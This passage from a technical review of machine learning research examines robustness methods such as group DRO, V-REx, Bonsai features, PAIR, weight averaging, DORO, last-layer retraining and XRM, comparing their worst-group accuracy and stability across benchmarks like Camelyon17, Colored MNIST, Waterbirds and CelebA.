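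Because the wrong labels caused a lasting difference in loss, this experiment shows the effect of concentrated weights more clearly than that of random noise. *Contextures* (2025) reports a related result for methods that minimise the loss on the worst individual examples, without predefined groups. On a dataset for predicting reoffending, wrong labels had little effect on ERM but made training with two of these methods highly unstable. Group DRO averages the loss within each group before comparing groups, so a few wrong labels should do less damage unless the group is small.

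No experiment here tests whether noise in a group's loss shifts the group weights enough to produce a different final model. On Camelyon17, group DRO's results varied only slightly more between runs than ERM's, so any extra variation from its weights was too small to detect there.

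## What makes the results steadier?

On Camelyon17, runs seem to start differing from each other while the network learns its features, so one remedy is to learn better features before applying any domain-based objective. Other remedies change how the penalty is introduced during training, average several models, or prevent noise from changing the weight group DRO gives each group.

### Richer initial features

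Zhang and colleagues start from a network that already represents many potentially useful features. They build it with Rich Feature Construction, or *Bonsai*, which has a discovery stage and a synthesis stage.

Discovery trains several networks in turn, each from random weights:

1. Train the first network with ERM on the pooled data, and stop when it starts to overfit a validation set.
2. Split the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
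3. Train a second network to minimise the larger of the average losses on these two sets.
4. For a third round, split the data again by the second network's results, and minimise the largest average loss over all four sets.

Step 3 is group DRO with groups based on the first network's mistakes, so it needs no domain labels. Colored MNIST illustrates why this uncovers new features. The first network relies on colour, so colour predicts the label correctly for every image in one group and incorrectly for every image in the other. Digit shape predicts the wrong label for 25% of the images in each group. No mixture of colour and shape has a lower worst-case error than shape alone, so the second round favours shape.

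Synthesis then combines the discovered features in one network. Each network from the discovery step labels all the training examples with its own predictions. A new network learns to reproduce every set of labels, using shared features and a separate linear output layer for each set. The loss gives the examples that all the networks got right the same total weight as the remaining examples, so the many easy examples don't dominate. The user then replaces the separate output layers with a single new one and trains with ERM, V-REx or another method, either freezing the shared features or letting them change.

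With ordinary initialisation on Camelyon17, ERM scored 66.6 ± 9.8% and V-REx 69.1 ± 8.1%. The table shows the results with Bonsai features, over five seeds and with settings tuned on familiar hospitals:

| Initial features | ERM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, trainable | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 73.4 ± 3.3 |
| Two rounds, frozen | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 77.9 ± 2.7 |
| Three rounds, frozen | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 72.7 ± 5.4 |

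With frozen two-round features, accuracy rose and the spread fell by at least about two thirds. ERM did as well as V-REx, so the gain came from the features, not the penalty. The difference between the two methods has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +4 points, much narrower than with ordinary initialisation.

With only five seeds, the size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. If ERM's true standard deviation had not changed and results were normally distributed, a difference as large as that between 9.8 and 2.6 would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. The 11.6-point gain in ERM's mean has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 24 points. All these results also come from the same ten test slides.

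Freezing may help both ERM and V-REx because further training would otherwise overwrite some of the discovered features. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that freezing helps because the penalties are too weak to keep a network at a good solution, but ERM has no penalty and freezing helped it about as much as V-REx.

The synthesis stage also raises the score. The combined features gave 78%, compared with 73.2 ± 5.7% for the second discovery network by itself. The third discovery network scored 61.8 ± 10.2%, which helps explain why three rounds did worse than two. An extra round also forces the synthesised network to fit more features, including poor ones, into a representation of the same size.

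Richer features helped on Colored MNIST, but the penalty was still essential. The table gives test accuracy over ten runs. IGA penalises differences between the domains' gradients.

| Method | ERM start | Bonsai start | Frozen Bonsai features |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 70.3 ± 0.4 | 69.9 ± 0.4 |
| IRM | 68.9 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.5 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |
| CLOvE | 63.7 ± 2.5 | 67.1 ± 3.8 | 68.4 ± 0.8 |
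| IGA | 50.7 ± 4.2 | 69.4 ± 0.7 | 70.0 ± 0.8 |
| ERM | 27.3 ± 0.4 | 43.4 ± 2.8 | 35.6 ± 1.2 |

ERM with frozen Bonsai features scored only 35.6% on Colored MNIST, because better features can't fix its failure on this task. ERM succeeded with Bonsai features on Camelyon17, which suggests that its main problem there was failing to learn useful features. Zhang and colleagues chose the Colored MNIST settings using the test domain. They say this most favours starting from ERM pretraining, because the results of that approach depend heavily on how long pretraining lasts.

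Bonsai also keeps the easy features, which some related methods discard. Zhang and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST where shape predicts the training labels better than colour. On this version, V-REx with frozen Bonsai features reached 84.0 ± 1.2%. PI, which looks for the second-easiest features, fell to 51.0 ± 4.7%, from 70.9% on the original task.

The main drawback is the extra computation. On Camelyon17, each discovery round takes 10 passes through the data, synthesis takes 20 and the final training takes 10. The two-round version therefore needs 50 passes, compared with 10 for ERM, although the last 10 need less computation when the features are frozen.

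Bonsai also adds settings to tune, such as the weight decay used during synthesis. Zhang and colleagues kept it very weak. When they raised it to 0.01, the strength they used for ordinary training, ERM with frozen features scored 75.2 ± 7.8%, so most of the variation came back. A user could detect this problem without test data, because the synthesised network then matched the discovery networks' labels on only 94.9% of held-out images, compared with 97.4% under weaker decay.

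In return, the penalty weight becomes easier to tune. With frozen Bonsai features, test accuracy on Camelyon17 changed smoothly with the penalty weight, and validation accuracy became a more reliable guide for choosing the weight.

### ERM pretraining and a lower learning rate

A remedy that takes less compute is to train with ERM first and then switch to V-REx with the penalty at full strength, instead of increasing the penalty gradually. In the Colored MNIST experiments of Eastwood and colleagues described earlier, this raised V-REx's mean accuracy by about 16 points and cut its standard deviation to an eighth. They used ERM for 400 of the 600 training steps, so pretraining did not lengthen the run.

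They also observed that lowering the learning rate after pretraining seemed to stabilise the methods, plausibly because it shortens the first steps after the penalty switches on. Suppose the risks in two domains differ by 0.10 at that point. At $\beta=5{,}000$, the largest value they tried, the weights on the two domains' gradients jump to about 250 and −250. Their optimiser, Adam, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, but at its usual settings it takes hundreds of steps to adjust fully, so the first steps can be several times longer than normal.

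Eastwood and colleagues present the lower learning rate and the replacement of penalty schedules as observations they had not tested in separate experiments. They also lowered the learning rate throughout each Colored MNIST run, so the results don't isolate its effect.

Pretraining does not steady every method. It raised IGA's mean accuracy from 50.7% to 57.7% but increased the standard deviation from 1.4 to 3.3 points. On Camelyon17, V-REx's results varied widely even with ERM pretraining, probably because each run started from its own ERM features. The length of pretraining also needs tuning, as the earlier Colored MNIST results showed.

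### Penalty weights that adapt during training

Chen and colleagues proposed Pareto invariant risk minimisation (*PAIR*), which adjusts the penalty weights at every step. It tracks the average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty. Including the V-REx penalty rules out some of the false solutions that IRMv1 alone allows. Chen and colleagues proved that, in a family of two-feature problems like TwoBits, the combined constraints allow exactly the same predictors as the original form of IRM.

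Training has two phases. The first minimises only the average loss, as ERM does. In the second, the user assigns a preference $p_i$ to each quantity $L_i$, and a solver chooses weights that move the model towards

$$p_1L_1=p_2L_2=p_3L_3$$

while looking for a *Pareto optimal* model, one where no quantity can improve without another getting worse. This can reach compromises that no fixed penalty weight can. In the earlier example of three models, no fixed weight selects the middle one, which has an average loss of 0.45 and a penalty of 0.6. Preferences of 1 for the loss and 0.75 for the penalty do, because $1\times0.45=0.75\times0.6$.

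By default, Chen and colleagues set the preferences to 1, $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$. If the average loss is 0.5, the rule then requires a variance of $5\times10^{-13}$ across the domains' risks. Training is unlikely to reach a variance that low, so the solver keeps pushing both penalties down.

On Colored MNIST, fixed weights on the same three quantities gave 65.8 ± 2.9% over ten runs, and PAIR, which adapts the weights, gave 69.2 ± 0.7%. Adapting the weights raised the mean and reduced the spread. But V-REx alone scored 68.6 ± 0.7%, so PAIR mostly removed difficulties caused by combining two penalties.

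On Camelyon17, the mean rose from 67.0% with fixed weights to 74.0% with PAIR, but the standard deviation stayed about the same, at 6.6 and 7.0 points. PAIR had a higher mean than fixed weights on each of six WILDS datasets, but the spread shrank on three and grew on three. The similar spread on Camelyon17 fits the evidence that runs on that dataset learn different features, because PAIR does not diversify features.

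PAIR needs a separate gradient for each quantity, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by using only the output layer's gradients to set the weights, and this worked equally well on Colored MNIST. On a modified version of the task, they also found that PAIR was fairly insensitive to the preferences and that an extensive search over fixed weights did no better than PAIR.

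They applied the same idea to model selection, choosing among trained models by their penalties as well as their validation accuracy. In the Colored MNIST domain where colour is misleading, this raised IRM's accuracy from 9.9% to 24.2% and group DRO's from 9.9% to 13.0%, both still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Averaging weights or predictions

Even late in training, a network's parameters keep moving, so its test accuracy depends partly on when training stops. *Stochastic weight averaging* (SWA) reduces this dependence by averaging the parameters from several points in one run. If $\omega_t$ denotes the parameters at step $t$, and the user saves a snapshot every $c$ steps from step $m$ onwards, *SelfReg* (2021) gives the average as

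$$\omega_{\text{SWA}}=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\omega_{m+ic}$$

*SWAD* (2021) describes a version of weight averaging in which the network first trains normally, then continues with a high or cyclical learning rate so that the averaged snapshots come from different low points of the loss. The paper's own method, also called SWAD, takes snapshots more densely and does better than ERM in domain generalisation.

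A one-parameter example shows how averaging parameter snapshots helps. Near a minimum $\theta^*$, the loss is about $L^*+\frac h2(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply it curves. If snapshots scatter around $\theta^*$ with variance $\tau^2$, a single snapshot has an expected excess loss of $\frac h2\tau^2$, and the average of ten independent snapshots has a tenth of that.

The argument for using SWA in domain generalisation is that it finds *flat* minima, where $h$ is small. If the best parameters in a new domain differ from $\theta^*$ by $\delta$, the extra loss is about $\frac h2\delta^2$, which is lower when the curve is flatter. *SWAD* reports that SWA finds flatter minima than both ERM and a method designed to find them. However, flatness doesn't show which feature a model uses. A network that relies on colour could also sit at a flat minimum and still fail when the link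 between colour and label reverses.

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) adds little overhead because it needs only one extra copy of the parameters and produces a single network. But all of its snapshots come from the same run, so it mainly removes variation caused by the choice of stopping point. If runs with different seeds learn different features, averaging within each run doesn't remove that difference.

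Averaging the parameters of separately initialised networks usually does not work, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Averaging their parameters then gives a different function.

An *ensemble* avoids this problem by combining the networks' predictions, for example by majority vote. Suppose each of five networks has a 70% chance of being right on each image, independently of the others. Their majority vote is then right 84% of the time. If all five fail on the same 30% of images, the vote is right 70% of the time, no better than a single network.

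Adding networks to an ensemble makes the vote depend less on any one seed, so results vary less between ensembles. Mean accuracy improves only if the networks make different mistakes. That is plausible on Camelyon17, where results differ so much between seeds, but not for ERM on Colored MNIST, where nearly every run relies on colour. An ensemble of five also takes five times as much computation to train and use, and it hides the variation between its members unless researchers report each member's results.

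### Steadier group weights

Wrong labels can destabilise DRO methods that have no group labels and focus on the individual examples with the highest losses. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. The methods' test accuracy jumped up and down during training, while their training loss fell steadily. This suggests that the fault was in the objective rather than the optimiser.

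To test the role of outliers, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had deleted 1,000 of the 5,049. The DRO methods then became stable, but the instability returned when the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels.

Their remedy, DORO, discards the small fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses before calculating the DRO loss. One such loss, conditional value at risk (*CVaR*), averages the highest fraction $\alpha$ of losses. With a batch of 200, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, DORO drops the two highest losses and averages about the next 20. An example dropped at one step can return later.

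"DORO: Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization" tests DORO with CVaR and a second DRO method on three datasets: COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. DORO raised mean worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.7 points. Its effect on variation between seeds was less consistent, as the confidence interval narrowed in four comparisons and widened in two. The largest gain was on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy with CVaR rose from 66.4% to 72.2% but the interval widened from ± 2.3 to ± 3.1.

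DORO made individual runs steadier. During CVaR training on CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between epochs from 21.5 to 16.8 points, and that of average accuracy from 11.5 to 4.0. ERM's figures were still lower, at 8.6 and 0.7. With swings this large, the result depends heavily on which epoch the researcher keeps. Zhai and colleagues chose it using a validation set with group labels.

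The extra computation is small, but discarding hard examples may remove the ones that matter most. CelebA's 1,387 blond men make up 0.85% of its training images, so training with $\varepsilon=0.01$ could in principle discard all of them. On CelebA with $\alpha=0.2$, worst-group accuracy was highest at $\varepsilon=0.005$ and fell when $\varepsilon$ was too large.

Zhai and colleagues left extending their method to group DRO for future work. Removing outliers separately within each group would keep small groups from disappearing, but it would be crude in Waterbirds, where one image is 1.8% of the smallest group.

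#### Smoothed weights in reinforcement learning

Another approach keeps every example and smooths the group losses over time. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted group DRO to reinforcement learning, where a language model gets rewards for correct answers to maths problems. They group the problems by the model's recent success rate, so the groups change as the model improves. A problem moves to another group only when its success rate crosses the boundary by a set margin, which keeps noise from moving it back and forth.

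For each group $b$, the method keeps a moving average of the mean loss $\bar\ell_t(b)$ and uses it to set the weight:

$$S_t(b)=(1-\rho)S_{t-1}(b)+\rho\,\bar\ell_t(b),\qquad \omega_t(b)=\exp\big(\eta_q\,\mathrm{clip}(S_t(b),-C,C)\big)$$

The number $\rho$ sets how quickly old losses fade from the moving average. Standard group DRO sums losses, so random noise accumulates, but in a moving average the noise stays bounded. With $\rho=0.1$ and independent noise, the standard deviation of the noise in the average settles at about 23% of that of a single loss estimate. Clipping limits the score to the range from $-C$ to $C$, so no group's weight can exceed another's by more than a factor of $e^{2\eta_qC}$.

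Using the mean loss also removes a bias towards common groups, which would accumulate a larger total loss simply because they contain more problems.

Smoother weights focus less sharply on the worst group. If the weights are proportional to $\exp(\eta L_b)$, where $L_b$ is the current loss of group $b$, the method effectively minimises a soft maximum that satisfies

$$\max_bL_b\ \le\ \frac1\eta\log\sum_{b=1}^{B}e^{\eta L_b}\ \le\ \max_bL_b+\frac{\log B}{\eta}$$

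With ten groups and $\eta=10$, the soft maximum is at most 0.23 above the true maximum. A smaller $\eta$ makes the weights less sensitive to noise but loosens this bound.

Panaganti and colleagues tested the idea in a small study on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They measured worst-group Pass@1, the share of problems in the worst group that the model solves on its first attempt:

| Training method | Worst-group Pass@1 | Groups with substantial weight |
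|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.9% | – |
| Group DRO with unstable weights | 37.7% | about 12 |
| Group DRO with smoothed, debiased weights | 39.6% | about 24 |

The steadier version spread its weight over twice as many groups and had the best result. But the comparison reports only one figure per method and no variation across seeds, so chance could explain the 1.9-point gap between the two versions of group DRO. It also doesn't separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of correcting the bias.

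In the main experiments, the new weights raised average pass@8, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts, from 50.7% to 55.7% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. It rose from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion model and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the 8-billion model. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they are weak evidence of how steady training was.

A second method from the same paper reduces gradient noise by making more attempts at problems where the outcome is least predictable. Suppose group $b$ makes up a share $q_b$ of the problems, and $n_b$ attempts per problem give a gradient variance of $v_b/n_b$. For a fixed average number of attempts, the total $\sum_bq_bv_b/n_b$ is smallest when $n_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. With two equally common groups, variances of 1 and 9, and an average of four attempts, the best split is two and six,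 which lowers the total from 1.25 under an equal split to 1.0.

In practice, the algorithm learns the allocation during training instead of calculating it from known variances. It reduced the estimated noise in the training signal by 23% to 37% compared with equal allocation, depending on the model. Panaganti and colleagues calculated that estimate from training logs, and it does not measure how much final results vary between seeds.

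Both methods keep the average number of attempts unchanged but add bookkeeping. For the 4-billion-parameter model, calculating the weights took 0.36 seconds per training step with the reweighting method and 0.45 seconds with the allocation method, compared with 0.04 seconds in ordinary training.

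## When does group DRO beat ERM on known groups?

In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO made large gains over ERM on datasets where every group in the test data also occurs in training. The worst-case objective may not account for all of these gains, because group DRO also samples every group equally often, which alone removes the correlation between the spurious feature and the label.

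### Balancing without a worst-case objective

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with two ways of balancing the data. *Subsampling* cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training. *Balanced sampling* keeps all the data but draws each group equally often. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds and 98% of the birds on land are landbirds. After balancing, both figures are 50%, so the background alone no longer helps predict the type of bird.

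Balanced sampling is roughly group DRO with the group weights frozen, so the difference between the two measures what the worst-case objective adds. Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset, and trained each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over the five runs:

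| Dataset | ERM | Balanced sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 |
| CelebA | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.0 ± 0.7 |

Group DRO beat ERM by 7.0 points on average, and balanced sampling alone accounts for 4.9 of them. The remaining 2.1 points come from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, balanced sampling and group DRO both average 81.3%, against 75.5% for ERM. MultiNLI was also the only dataset where a significance test found a difference among the three methods that use group labels.

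Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its spurious feature is weak. Negation words occur in only 7% of the training pairs, so a model has to learn the real task anyway, and balancing wastes data that it needs. Subsampling keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. But it keeps a similarly small share of Waterbirds, 224 of 4,795 images, and does very well there. So discarding data must hurt only when the task needs many examples, as judging whether one sentence contradicts another plausibly does. The explanation fits balanced sampling less well, because its best MultiNLI run lasted two epochs, long enough to sample about two thirds of the pairs in the three large groups.

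Subsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO, and it needed little regularisation. Limiting all three methods to weak regularisation lowered average worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for balanced sampling. Group DRO and balanced sampling both depend on regularisation, whereas subsampling removes examples, which changes what even an unregularised network has to fit.

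In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) found the same dependence on CelebA. With ordinary training, sampling the rare group more often hardly changed its test accuracy. The oversampling worked as intended when they limited the size of each example's gradient and added noise, a technique from privacy-preserving training that also prevents memorisation.

### How large is the lead over ERM?

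Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, ran a broader benchmark with 20 methods, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. They tried 16 random combinations of settings per method, then repeated the best one with three seeds. In the tests with known groups, they chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, so the results show the best each method could reach. *Loss weighting* here means weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size, and MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs:

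| Dataset | ERM | Balanced sampling | Loss weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 86.9 ± 0.7 | 78.6 ± 1.0 |
| CelebA | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 87.4 ± 0.8 | 89.7 ± 0.2 | 89.0 ± 0.7 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 72.5 ± 0.0 | 70.6 ± 1.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 ± 0.8 | 68.8 ± 0.4 | 76.0 ± 0.7 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 0.4 |

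Over these five datasets, group DRO averages 80.0%, compared with 69.0% for ERM, 79.3% for balanced sampling and 80.7% for loss weighting. Balancing can therefore account for the whole average gain over ERM. MultiNLI is again the only dataset where group DRO clearly beats both simpler methods.

The size of group DRO's lead over ERM depends heavily on who ran the experiment. The next table gives the lead in points:

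| Dataset | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.7 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 7.2 | 26.4 |
| MultiNLI | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.2 |

On CelebA, group DRO scored between 87% and 89% in all three papers, while ERM ranged from 48% to 80%. All three chose ERM models by worst-group accuracy, so a likely reason for the spread in ERM scores is the range of settings each paper tried. Idrissi and colleagues searched widely, with batch sizes from 2 to 128, and their best ERM model on Waterbirds used batches of four images and about 257 epochs. In their Waterbirds results, group DRO beat ERM by 1.6 points, which is about one standard error of the difference.

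The starting network also affects the results. When Yang and colleagues varied the architecture and pretraining data, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 39.6% to 82.7%. Given this variation, group DRO's most dependable result in these comparisons is its lead of about 10 points on MultiNLI.

### Retraining only the last layer

Even a network that relies on the background may have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They then measured worst-group accuracy on normal test images and on images with a plain grey background:

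| Training birds on matching background | Normal test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Although the network in the last row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, it classified birds about as accurately as the other networks when the background was removed. Its features described the bird, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

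*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) trains a network with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and then refits that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. The refit is ordinary logistic regression, so it takes very little computation.

The ImageNet pretraining might have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed an easy digit, 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a harder object that determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, refitting the last layer recovered nearly all the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom half alone. When the digit always agreed with the label, refitting still worked well if the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks.

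In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, DFR did much better than group DRO on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.0 ± 0.3%. It did slightly better on CelebA (90.4 ± 0.1%) and about as well on CivilComments (69.6 ± 0.2%), but worse on MultiNLI (68.5 ± 0.2%, against 76.0% for group DRO). Refitting one layer adds little randomness, so DFR's small spreads may understate how much its results can vary. If several runs share a frozen network, their spread leaves out any variation in the features, as it did when Teney and colleagues refitted classifiers on Camelyon17.

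DFR also trains on held-out data, and some of its advantage may come from these extra images. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, and half of its waterbirds are on land. If waterbirds are as common in the validation set as in the training set, it has well over 100 images of waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

Whether the last layer is responsible for low worst-group accuracy depends on the dataset. Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the features and of the last layer separately. Balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by a spurious correlation and by 11.9 points on those dominated by unequal class sizes. It had no effect on datasets where the main problem was rare attributes, such as MultiNLI, but balancing the feature training raised accuracy there by 1.1 points.

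Higher worst-group accuracy does not prove that a retrained model ignores the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Very few examples

The experiments described so far had at least 56 training examples in the smallest group and usually over 1,000. In April 2026, the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested group DRO with far fewer. Most of its datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature agreed with the label 98% of the time, which left two minority groups, while the asymmetric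 versions had one.

The researchers trained a small network from random weights with ERM, then continued training it with group DRO or DFR. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset (spurious feature) | Version | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| | Asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| CelebA, smiling (watermark) | Symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
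| | Asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| CelebA, blond hair (gender) | Symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| | Asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Camelyon17 (hospital's stain colour) | Symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| | Asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Follicles (size) | Original data | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO improved on ERM in eight of the nine cases and raised the average from 22% to 48%. DFR averaged 36%. But on the blond-hair task, group DRO gained only one or two points with eight blond men in the training set, whereas it gains tens of points with 1,387.

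The design put both group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage. The ERM network had usually fitted every training image, which left group DRO little loss to act on. DFR had to reuse training images, although Kirichenko and colleagues had found that held-out images work much better. DFR did best on Follicles, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight.

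The results are also noisy. A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it hard to pick a good model. The researchers also tried inferring group labels by clustering heat maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. On the symmetric smiling task, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. Yet group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with these labels and 4.8% with the true ones. Wrong labels should not help, so the 36-point difference probably reflects chance in training and model selection. The tables in the reproducibility study do not include the spread over seeds, and the researchers selected models by average accuracy over the groups, which lets worst-group accuracy vary more.

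Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method, averaging 63%. It creates new minority examples instead of reweighting existing ones. It edits images until the classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher then determines whether the true label has changed too. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, so this method had information that group DRO lacked.

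### When the minority group itself changes

Group DRO assumes that each group looks the same at test time as in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) broke this assumption for one minority group in each of three datasets. In Colored MNIST, that group's test images were rotated by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test time. In CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only at test time.

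Their own method extends group DRO by also allowing each group's features to shift. If $z(x)$ is the input to the last layer and $n_g$ is the size of group $g$, it minimises

$$\max_g\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\max_{\lVert z'-z(x)\rVert\le\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}}\ell(z',y)\right]$$

The inner maximum moves each example's features in the direction that raises its loss, up to a limit. The limit is wider for small groups, whose few examples are a poorer guide to what the group may look like later. In Waterbirds, it is about eight times as wide for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three seeds:

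| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted | Extended method, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1 ± 0.3 | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 71.8 ± 2.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |

On CelebA, glasses alone lowered group DRO's score by almost 30 points. The extended method recovered 12 of those points, far more than the variation between seeds. Its 5.9-point advantage on Colored MNIST is only slightly larger than its standard error of 5.0 points. Group DRO's spread there grew from 0.3 to 8.2 points under the shift. This is a sign of underspecification, because nothing in training determines how a network should treat rotated images of that group. Jo and colleagues did not run ERM on the shifted data, so we can't tell how much of group DRO's lead over ERM remains.

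Accuracy on Waterbirds rose under the shift because three landbird species are mislabelled "waterbird" in the standard dataset, as suspected. With corrected labels and no shift, group DRO scored 94.1 ± 0.6%, 3.5 points more than on the standard version. Many published differences between methods on Waterbirds are smaller than that.

### Training without group labels

If nobody has labelled the groups, group DRO can use the classes as groups instead. Yang and colleagues did this, choosing models by their worst-class accuracy on the validation data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.0% with group labels to 68.3% without them on CelebA, and from 76.0% to 64.1% on MultiNLI. The change in how they chose models explains little of this drop, since it lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy by only 5.0 points on CelebA and 0.4 points on MultiNLI.

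Another option is to infer the groups from a model's mistakes. *Just Train Twice* trains one model briefly, then a second that trains on the first model's errors more often. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 74.1%, barely above ERM's 73.5% and below the 76.2% from drawing the classes equally often. The first model has to stop training before it memorises the rare examples, because after that it makes no mistakes on them. Choosing when to stop usually requires the group labels that the method was meant to replace.

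Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, addressed this problem with cross-risk minimisation (*XRM*):

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each.
2. During training, have each network predict the labels of the other half. If it is confidently wrong about an example, the other network starts training on that wrong label.
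3. At the end, separate the examples that a network misclassified without having trained on them from the rest. Combining this split with the labels gives the groups for group DRO.

A network that relies on background will classify a held-out waterbird on land as a landbird. Step 2 then trains the other network to make the same error, so both rely on the background even more, and their mistakes identify the minority groups more accurately. Memorising the training images doesn't hide these mistakes, because each network is tested on the half of the data it never trains on. XRM needs no human group labels, because it has its own rule for choosing settings and can infer groups for the validation data.

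Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 87% on Waterbirds using XRM's groups. With true groups, Idrissi and colleagues got a similar 87.1%, but Jo and colleagues got 90.6%. The best-tuned ERM was only slightly lower, at 85.5%, but it needed group labels for validation.

Inferring groups works less well when the spurious feature is complex or the minority is tiny. In the reproducibility study, clustering heat maps gave usable group labels for only five of the nine datasets. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, replacing the true group labels with inferred ones cut group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected model's 42.1%.

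### Group labels for validation

Group labels can be worth more for choosing a model than for training it. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their comparison but chose models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over their four datasets:

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
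| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Selecting models by worst-group accuracy raised that accuracy by about 15 points for both ERM and group DRO, while switching from ERM to group DRO raised it by 7 or 8. ERM that used group labels only for validation therefore beat group DRO that used them only for training.

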